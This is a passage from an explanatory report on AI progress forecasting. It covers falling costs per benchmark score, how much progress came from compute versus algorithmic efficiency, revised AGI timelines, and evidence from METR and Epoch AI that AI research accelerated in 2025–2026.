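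Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, updated the measurement for Epoch AI that September. They used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost of achieving a given score had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

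The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. This may be because companies can charge extra for a new ability until rivals catch up. Prices also fall faster for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, than for games, at 7- to 10-fold.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but it compared prices per token. Reasoning models use many more tokens, so the price per answer can rise even as the price per token falls. Both newer studies count the tokens, but their results still differ, perhaps because they cover different periods and benchmarks.

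Even the lower estimates may be too high for ordinary users. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the full Epoch report, notes that the method assumes customers always switch to the cheapest model that can do the job. Developers may also train small models for the tests, which would make these models look like better substitutes for large ones than they are.

### Why the best models became more expensive

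The price of reaching any fixed score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model cost 3 to 18 times more each year. Both can happen if each new record score needs much more computing than the last.

Suppose that any given level of performance becomes eight times cheaper every year, but that each year's best model reaches a level that takes 40 times as much computing as the previous best. Running the best model then costs 40 / 8 = 5 times more each year:

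| Cost of one task | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year's best performance | $1.00 | $0.13 | $0.02 |
| Second year's best performance | not available | $5.00 | $0.63 |
| Third year's best performance | not available | not available | $25.00 |

By the third year, the price of the best performance available has risen 25-fold, while the price of the first year's performance has fallen to one sixty-fourth of what it was. At that point, 63 cents also buys better performance than a dollar did at the start.

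The more spending contributes to progress, the more progress would slow if budgets stopped growing. To estimate spending's contribution, Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast scores improved with and without adjusting for cost. On GPQA, the best-value models improved about half as fast at constant cost as they did without the adjustment. Higher spending made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench. A model that cost $0.10 to run on AIME could score about as well as one that cost $1 had three months earlier.

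The AIME result can be reconciled with Ord's finding that 92% of the gain on a similar test came from longer thinking, because Ord compared two models at about the same time, while Gundlach and colleagues followed prices over a year and a half. Longer thinking can account for nearly all of a new model's advantage at release and then become affordable within months.

This weakens the case for later AGI forecasts based on running costs. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI can cost up to five times as much as human labour. If the first capable system cost 20 times as much as human labour, its price would have to fall fourfold, which would take seven to ten months if prices fell five- to tenfold a year, the rate Epoch gives. In the meantime, a developer could use the system for its own research.

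Ord's argument still matters for how long the best models can keep improving at their recent pace. A cost that grows fivefold a year is about 3,000 times higher after five years, and few customers could pay that. Progress would then depend on what a fixed budget can buy. The evidence from GPQA suggests it would slow substantially but not stop.

### Weak transfer and learning on the job

Reasoning models also disappointed the many people in the industry who had hoped that training a model to reason about mathematics and code would make it better at everything else. That hope had some basis, because training models to follow instructions had improved them across almost every kind of request. But reasoning models did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event. 80,000 Hours quotes a senior employee of an AI company who moved their AGI forecast later because this route to very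 fast progress now seemed closed.

Ord thinks the limited transfer may be due to how little information reinforcement learning provides. Text from the internet covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, so pretraining improved models at all of them. Reinforcement learning provides far less information, and all of it concerns tasks the developer chose. Earlier systems trained this way were also narrow. For example, one DeepMind system was superhuman at the board game Go but could not have played noughts and crosses. Ord's hypothesis fits the limited transfer better than it fits R1-Zero's rapid progress in mathematics.

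Even if skills transfer weakly to messier work, a company can train a model on that work directly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its programming agent Claude Code seemed much better at working on their own by the end of 2025, and 80,000 Hours attributes this to specific training for such tasks. Direct training is slower and more expensive than relying on transfer, because somebody has to build practice tasks for each kind of work. It is also harder where a computer can't check the result.

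The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel emphasised another weakness of language models, their lack of what researchers call continual learning. A new employee learns from mistakes and becomes much more useful over the first few months. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so although it can make notes and read them later, it does not build up skill in the same way. Patel thought this helped explain why models were becoming impressive as fast as optimists had predicted, while their usefulness was growing only at the slower rate that pessimists had predicted.

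In METR's comparison of programmers, outside contractors took at least five times as long as people who already knew the software, which gives some idea of how much such learning helps. An AI that never gains this familiarity could therefore do well on self-contained tests and still be a poor replacement for an experienced employee.

Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, took this objection more seriously than most claims about the limits of current AI. He also named a related weakness, that models need far more examples than people do. But he doubted that AI had to overcome either problem before it could speed up AI research. In his view, developers could combine what thousands of copies learn on the job, update the model regularly and give it very large files of notes. If that were enough to automate most of the research, AI could then help solve continual learning. There was little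 visible progress on the problem in 2025, so forecasters had almost no evidence to decide who was right.

### The *AI 2027* authors revise their model

At the end of December 2025 the authors of *AI 2027*, now working as the AI Futures Project, published a new forecasting model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of programming about three to five years later than the model they had published in April. In the comparison they analyse most closely, the date of a superhuman programmer moved from January 2027 to December 2031. They break down the five years roughly as follows:

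| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates programming | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly about the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

Part of the largest item corrects a mistake in the April model, which assumed that if AI made research twice as productive, methods would improve twice as fast for as long as the productivity gain lasted. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. A company whose AI writes 90% of its code might need that help just to keep improving at the old rate. The April model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help in the early stages.

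80,000 Hours reports that allowing for these diminishing returns moved the authors' forecasts one to two years later. The authors write that improvements to their forecasting model changed their views more than anything they observed during the year. Their revision is therefore only weak evidence that AI progress in 2025 was disappointing.

They do not simply adopt the model's output as their own forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their personal medians for AGI, defined there as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved back roughly two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, after standing at the end of 2029 in August. Lifland's moved back roughly three and a half years over the same period, from 2031 to January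 2035, after standing at 2033 in July.

*The Guardian* and some other newspapers reported the change misleadingly. They compared a median from the new model with 2027, which had been the authors' most likely year, not their median.

In December, Kokotajlo also considered the limits to reinforcement learning (RL). METR's time horizons had been growing faster since 2024. He thought this was more likely to be a temporary result of companies rapidly increasing RL compute than the first sign of the runaway growth in *AI 2027*. In that case, he expected the trend to slow within a year or two as RL came to take up most of the training budget.

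## How much progress came from compute and how much from efficiency

Kokotajlo expected progress to slow once companies could no longer raise RL compute so quickly, and Todd and Erdil expected something similar for compute as a whole. These predictions depend on compute having produced a large part of AI's progress. If most of it came from better methods, a shortage of chips would delay AGI much less. Researchers who have tried to measure the split put efficiency's share between 5% and a little over half.

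### Epoch AI's estimate from published models

The best-known measurement is the 2024 study in which Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining performance halves about every eight months. Epoch gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers, without retraining any old models. It could use the 231 for which it knew the size, the amount of training text, the date and the score. Each score measures how well the model predicts a standard sample of text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles.

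Epoch then added progress over time to the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/(N × e^(gY))^α + B/(D × e^(hY))^β

Here Y is the number of years since a base year, and g and h are the yearly rates at which developers learn to get more out of each parameter and each token. A 2020 model performs as if it were larger and trained on more text than a 2015 model with the same N and D. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the total rate is g + h. The best fit gave a total of about 0.99, so the compute needed for the same performance halves every ln 2 / 0.99 = 0.70 years, or 8.4 months.

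Epoch roughly extrapolated that efficiency gains between 2014 and 2023 cut the compute needed for the same performance about 22,000-fold. The compute used grew about a million-fold, so efficiency accounted for 42% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. Epoch warned that no comparison in its data showed a saving of even 10,000-fold.

Epoch also estimated how much each factor had improved the models' predictions, by averaging its effect over every possible order of adding the factors. Compute was responsible for an estimated 60% to 95% of the improvement, depending on the models compared. Larger models and more text accounted for 81% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3, but 93% between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, because developers raised their compute budgets much faster in the later period.

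### Why the eight-month figure may be too fast

Epoch's equation assumes that all developers in a given year are equally efficient. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that efficiency varies between developers, and that a developer's methods influence how much compute and data it chooses to use.

If companies with weaker methods tend to use more data to catch up with better ones, extra data will look less useful than it is. Epoch's equation would then attribute some of the benefit of data to the passage of time and overstate the progress in methods. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the equation would understate that progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could look like 93% in the first case or 16.5% in the second.

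One comparison suggests that Epoch overestimates the rate of efficiency progress. The exponent β measures how strongly extra data reduces the loss. It is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the method fixed, but about 0.04 in Epoch's fit. The rate of progress in using data is a time coefficient divided by β, so a β nine times too small makes the estimated rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to all of the progress Epoch measured, its eight-month halving time would become more than six years.

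Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Epoch attributes its low exponent to the size of the models in its data. But the general problem affects almost every estimate based on published models, because compute was not assigned to companies at random.

### Removing innovations one at a time

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses both the method and the compute. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They then replaced one component at a time, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

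| Newer component | Older alternative | Compute saved by the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer, which keeps the numbers in a stable range | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting the parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a function inside the feed-forward part | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
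| Cosine schedule for the size of training steps | Other common schedules | Less than 1.05-fold |

The combined saving was smaller than these figures suggest. When the researchers reversed four of the changes at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, not the expected 3.55 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. Testing one component at a time can therefore overstate its value.

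Going all the way back to an LSTM raised the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from other studies: 2-fold for mixtures of experts, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Everything together comes to

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

which is about 290 times less than Epoch's 22,000.

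### Two changes that matter more with more compute

Most of the missing efficiency seems to come from the size of the models. Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best results:

L − 1.9 = A / C^a

The 1.9 is the loss that no model could remove, and C is training compute. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so it multiplies by about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute.

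A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so the later improvements help roughly as much at any size.

The switch from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's also saves more as compute budgets grow. At the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the savings since 2012 come out as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a log scale |
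|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| **Total** | **about 3,360** | **100%** |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Epoch's. Better data, better tokens and many small innovations could explain the rest.

This table relies on curves extended about 65,000-fold beyond the largest experiments, which used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule for training compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, and an earlier version of the paper gave 6,930. Researchers also have much less experience tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Epoch's 2024 study estimated the Transformer's advantage at only about 7-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 3 to 46.

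The total is therefore very uncertain, but the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of it in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried.

### No single rate of progress

If efficiency gains depend on scale, developers with different compute budgets have progressed at different rates. From 2012 to 2023, a developer training with 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained about 20-fold in efficiency from all these innovations, or 1.31-fold a year. One training with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would have gained 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Better hardware probably helped the smaller developer more than better methods did.

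The rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Imagine a company that trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, and never changes its method. Measured against an LSTM, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as models grow. Measured against a dense Transformer, its efficiency stays constant at twice the dense Transformer's.

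Both figures are correct, but only the second helps much in predicting what the company could do if its compute stopped growing. Developers no longer train large language models as LSTMs, so they can't gain again from switching away from them. A forecaster who assumes that efficiency would keep tripling every year with frozen compute is partly counting gains that came from compute.

Better methods can also help without more compute. The developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP still gained 20-fold, and a new design could bring large benefits at today's scale from the start. Such a design might be hard to find, though, because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, a scale-dependent innovation can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers short of compute may discard it.

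Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that limiting progress in methods would probably be an ineffective way to slow AI down without limits on compute. It describes scale dependence as only weak evidence that past rates of progress are a bad guide to future ones.

### How much of it is better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which may be the largest gap in their account. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model designs ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to the much newer OLMo-2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025. The oldest dataset contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest draws on the whole web and uses a trained filter to select the text most likely to improve a model.

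In Patel and Han's experiment, better data helped more than better model designs. They say a naive reading would be that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 was just better data engineering. Their experiment also starts with a Transformer, so it leaves out the switch to that design, which mattered most in Gundlach and colleagues' results. The two studies are reasonably consistent, since both suggest that later improvements to the Transformer's design did less than people had assumed.

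*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) made a similar argument a year earlier, but noted signs that new designs were becoming more important again. One of its examples is DeepSeek's compressed attention memory, though these measurements of training efficiency would barely capture it.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, returned to published models but allowed companies to differ. The "secret sauce" is whatever lets one company get better results than another from the same compute. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU. They adjusted the scores so that random guessing earns zero, and fitted this equation:

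ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + model

Here y is the score, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, which is 0 for a score of 50%. The terms on the right have the following meanings:

- **Compute:** ten times as much adds 0.79. A model that scored 50% would then score 69%, and one that scored 90% would score 95%.
- **Period:** the gain that all developers shared between October 2022 to September 2023 and a later period, at the same compute.
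- **Company:** a developer's average advantage over small developers.
- **Model:** whatever remains for an individual model.

Each of the last three terms converts to a compute multiplier of 10^(term/0.79). The shared gain by the last period was 0.69, a multiplier of about 7.5. DeepSeek's company term was 0.28, so it used compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as a small developer. Microsoft, at the other end of the range, had a factor of about 60.

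The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19 months apart, so a 7.5-fold gain works out to roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to Epoch's threefold. But the whole gain had already appeared by the middle period, so a yearly rate is a very rough summary.

Models from the same company also differed widely in efficiency. After adjusting for the release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The difference in scores is less dramatic, because raising a score takes so much compute. With the same compute, a model that scores 78% counts as about 41 times as efficient as one that scores 50%.

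### Compute and efficiency at the frontier

The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a score of 30.2%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. By Mertens and colleagues' figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute. The equation gives the contribution of each factor:

compute: 0.79 × log₁₀ 5,000 = 0.79 × 3.70 ≈ 2.9

shared efficiency: 0.79 × log₁₀ 7.5 = 0.79 × 0.88 ≈ 0.7

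The extra compute alone would have raised Llama 2's score from 30% to 89%, while the shared gain in efficiency alone would have raised it to only 46%. OpenAI's company term was 0.3 higher than Meta's, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3 and brought the total close to the actual rise of 2.5.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of a frontier model's performance score. Compute's share rose from 77% for Llama 2 to 88% for GPT-4.5.

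Efficiency mattered far more below the frontier. Among the main developers, the smallest training run that produced a score of at least 15% shrank 50-fold over the period, with shared progress and company skill contributing about equally. When small developers are included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold. Such efficiency gains probably also helped lower the price of running models.

### Why 80% to 90% is probably too high

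A 5,000-fold increase in training compute over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 is more than 200-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates four- to fivefold annual growth for the largest training runs. The difference comes from the choice of Llama 2 and from the figure used for GPT-4.5. Llama 2 was well behind the 2023 frontier, since GPT-4 had come out four months earlier with about 25 times as much compute. The GPT-4.5 figure, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outsider's estimate and is eight times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a later model.

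If compute had instead grown 4.5-fold a year over those 19 months, it would have risen about 11-fold:

0.79 × log₁₀ 11 ≈ 0.8

That is barely more than the 0.7 from shared efficiency. Under the same equation, compute can therefore account for most of the progress or only about half, depending on how much one thinks compute grew.

Mertens and colleagues checked their result by leaving out the outside estimates. DeepSeek's V3 then became the best model of the last period, and compute still made the largest contribution. But they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about what the usual rule gives from counting all 671 billion of its parameters. Only 37 billion are used for each token, so the true figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 18 times lower.

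The error changes the answer. V3 scored 73.2%, which is 1.84 higher than Llama 2 in log-odds. On the inflated figure, V3 used about 70 times as much compute as Llama 2, which would explain about 80% of the rise. On the corrected figure it used four times as much, which explains about 25%. (This keeps the coefficient of 0.79, which would itself change somewhat if all such models were counted correctly.)

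DeepSeek's factor of 2.3 is unreliable for the same reason, since overstating V3's compute makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is. The factor is the lowest of the ten main developers, which is odd for a company famous for efficiency. Even apart from the compute error, the statistical uncertainty ranges from about 0.6 to 8.

The result also depends on which models are included in the regression. For the 61 largest models from the main developers, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.47 instead of 0.79, and the shared efficiency gain is about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. These models matter most for the frontier, but 61 is a small sample. The full sample is also less varied than 809 separate models would be, because most of its entries are versions of about 200 base models.

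Distillation also distorts the results, because Mertens and colleagues count access to a stronger "teacher" model as part of a company's skill. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model at the end of the 50-fold fall, by cutting down a larger model and then training the smaller one to imitate it. The compute figure seems to cover only the imitation step.

The data also end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, because Mertens and colleagues had no figures for the compute those models use while thinking. When they added ten reasoning models, including o1, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The study can't show whether the reasoning models' gains came from better methods, more reinforcement learning or longer thinking.

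Relying mainly on one benchmark seems to be a smaller problem. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, compute's share of top scores was slightly lower, at about 75%. Shared efficiency rose 11-fold and the spread within companies was 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics.

### Other estimates of the split

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale to reduce the dependence on any one test. The researchers assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

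To find out what compute contributes by itself, they compared Llama models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Each 2.7-fold increase in compute added an average of 0.168 units. The best models had improved by another 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute could explain. To get that improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed to multiply it by

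e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

every year. Better methods thus contributed a little over half of the 0.55 units.

The sixfold figure is extremely uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50. The three Llama families gave rates of 4-, 5- and 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the last was so high. The calculation also assumes that methods help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict. Because it includes only training compute, it can count a gain from longer thinking as an improvement in training methods.

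Published estimates of algorithmic progress can look more consistent than they are. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three with similar implied halving times but questions whether they agree. Epoch's estimate of eight months is based on how well models up to 2023 predicted text. Amodei's six months is a guess that seems to include better hardware, and the third estimate, seven and a half months, is based on the prices of running open-weight models.

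Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that measured rates differ by a factor of more than ten, from about 9% a year to 3.2-fold a year. The high figure comes from the price study, and the low one from the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that does not depend on scale. The low figure is probably an underestimate of progress at fixed compute, because it excludes all gains from the Transformer, which helped even the smallest developers.

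Tadepalli also estimates that better software caused 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons, and alternative calculations give 40% and 52%. The closeness of these figures is slightly misleading because two of them assume compute grew 4.5-fold a year and differ only in the efficiency rate.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI accepts much of this criticism of its earlier work. It says relaxing some assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also thinks that better data may account for most of the progress, and a few scale-dependent changes for much of the measured gain. This uncertainty affects models of whether AI could speed up its own development.

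For recent frontier models, the evidence fits a roughly even split between compute and efficiency better than one that credits compute with 80% to 90% of progress. But some of the progress that researchers credit to efficiency would not have happened without the growth in compute.

### DeepSeek on these measurements

DeepSeek's main achievement with V3 was to reach the level of earlier models with far less compute. V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks after training for about an eleventh of the chip hours, so more compute cannot explain the result. The mixture-of-experts design probably roughly halved the compute needed, if the figure Gundlach and colleagues use applies to V3. The rest of the saving would have to come from better data, other methods and help from DeepSeek's own reasoning models.

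Going beyond the best existing models was a different matter. GPT-4.5, released two months after V3, scored 84.6% on MMLU-Pro to V3's 73.2%. In log-odds the gap is 0.70, and by Mertens and colleagues' main equation, closing it with the same methods takes

10^(0.70/0.79) ≈ 7.7

times as much compute. On DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, a training run that had taken about two months would have taken more than a year. With the lower coefficient for large models, it would have needed about 30 times as much compute. If DeepSeek had kept its compute fixed and waited for methods to improve threefold a year, even the smaller gap would have taken nearly two years to close.

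DeepSeek closed much of the gap to reasoning models sooner than that by adding reinforcement learning to V3 for under $300,000. Neither the regression nor Gundlach and colleagues' experiments cover that kind of improvement.

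## 2026: progress speeds up, and the search for the cause

Most of the evidence from 2026 went against the slowdown that Kokotajlo expected. Public benchmarks showed that progress had sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and Anthropic's internal data showed a further speed-up after October 2025.

The cause of the second speed-up matters a great deal for timelines. A company can move most of its training budget into reinforcement learning only once, but the acceleration could continue if AI models are speeding up the research that produces their successors.

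### Longer tasks and faster doubling

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its estimates of the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had previously tested. The table shows how many days the time horizon took to double.

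| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

At one doubling every 196 days, the horizon grows 3.6-fold a year. At one every 89 days, it grows 17-fold.

The choice of tasks accounts for some of the difference between the columns. Neither model had changed, but on the new tasks the original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. OpenAI released the models 29 months apart, so the doubling time between them dropped from about 188 days to 148. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But growth since 2024 was also much faster than the longer trend when measured on the original tasks, so the new tasks did not create the acceleration.

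The estimates for the best models remain rough. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The set also contains few tasks that the latest models fail, and when a model passes nearly every task, METR can conclude only that the model's horizon is long.

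*METR Time Horizons*, an outside commentary on the new figures, agreed with Kokotajlo and forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

### Eight curves and a test on unseen data

A recent run of good results can look like an acceleration by chance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested for this by making eight different curves compete to predict the progress of AI. Epoch used four measures:

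- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale;
- METR's time horizons, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

The simplest curve was a straight line, which means a constant rate of progress. Others bent upwards by varying amounts. The most extreme was a hyperbola,

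y = a + b / (t₀ − t)

which reaches infinity at the date t₀, much as the horizon does when each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

A flexible curve will nearly always match past results better than a straight line, because it can bend to follow random variation. Epoch therefore tested the curves on results it had not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the results up to June 2024 and used it to predict the scores of models released over the following six months. It then added the next result, refitted the curves and made new predictions, repeating this until the end of the data.

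The measure of accuracy was the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss. If a curve misses three models by 2, 4 and 4 points, its error is

√((4 + 16 + 16) / 3) ≈ 3.5 points

Squaring makes one large miss count more than several small ones. Epoch also checked whether a few results decided which curve came first, by repeating the comparison with one model or one stretch of data left out at a time.

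On three of the four measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted badly. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best across those three. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at similarly restricted conditions. The index also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

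The study makes the acceleration hard to dismiss as noise, but Epoch could not tell whether progress stepped up once to a faster, steady pace or will keep getting faster. A pair of straight lines describes the single step. Several upward-bending curves, which imply continued acceleration, fit individual measures almost as well.

It could not isolate the cause either, because written chains of reasoning, longer thinking and heavier use of reinforcement learning all arrived within the same few months. The three measures that accelerated also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

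### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, about two months after it had released Claude Opus 4.6. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from the size of the improvement on Anthropic's version of the ECI. It converts the rise into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. Starting from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, that gives

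12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

or more than two working weeks. Even at one doubling every 89 days, two months would normally bring only about 0.7 of a doubling. But the 87 hours is a conversion from one scale to another, and no one had measured Mythos Preview on enough tasks of that length to check it.

In a passage that the forum user andsoitis quotes, Anthropic attributed the improvement to specific advances that human researchers had made without meaningful help from the AI models of the time. The company added that it would keep watching for acceleration caused by AI.

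Outside analysts suspected that more training compute had also helped. According to leaked information, Mythos belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Opus. The essay's guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend, but it could still be a big step up for Anthropic. If so, the company would have brought forward some of its future growth in compute, and later models would improve more slowly. Todd also raised this possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and treated Mythos as a single data point.

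The two explanations could both be true, since a new method and a larger training run can improve the same model. Neither implies that progress had become permanently faster. One unusually good model could be the start of a steeper trend or a one-time jump, and it is impossible to tell which without seeing later models.

Revenue seemed to support the idea of an acceleration, although neither of the two main companies was growing much faster than before. Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

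Suppose OpenAI starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes. Similarly, a benchmark chart that follows whichever company is ahead can show progress speeding up when no single company has sped up. This is one reason to look at a single company over time.

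### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI's contribution to research and development, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

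The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the information it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees and met often with two researchers who study the acceleration for Anthropic. The company withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

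METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes, describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, but they can still be used to compare Anthropic's models with each other.

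The test for acceleration fits two straight lines to the scores, one before a chosen date and one after, and divides the second slope by the first. With October 2025 as the dividing date, the ratio for Anthropic's models was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The models therefore improved as much in twelve months as they previously would have in 23 months (interval 18 to 34).

METR judged overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the statistical interval because it also reflects doubts about what the index measures. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that team members disagreed with one another.

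The comparison period already includes Anthropic's first reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so at least part of the doubling came on top of the acceleration that Epoch found.

Much of the evidence for the acceleration comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Thezvi finds the acceleration convincing, but accepts that someone looking only at released models could instead see one step up at Mythos and no other change in the rate.

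The view that Mythos had merely achieved early the gains expected of later models became harder to defend as more models arrived. If it were right, the next models should have improved slowly, but the internal scores show no such slowdown. METR's researchers had regarded a marked acceleration as surprising, because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute.

### What "80% due to AI" means

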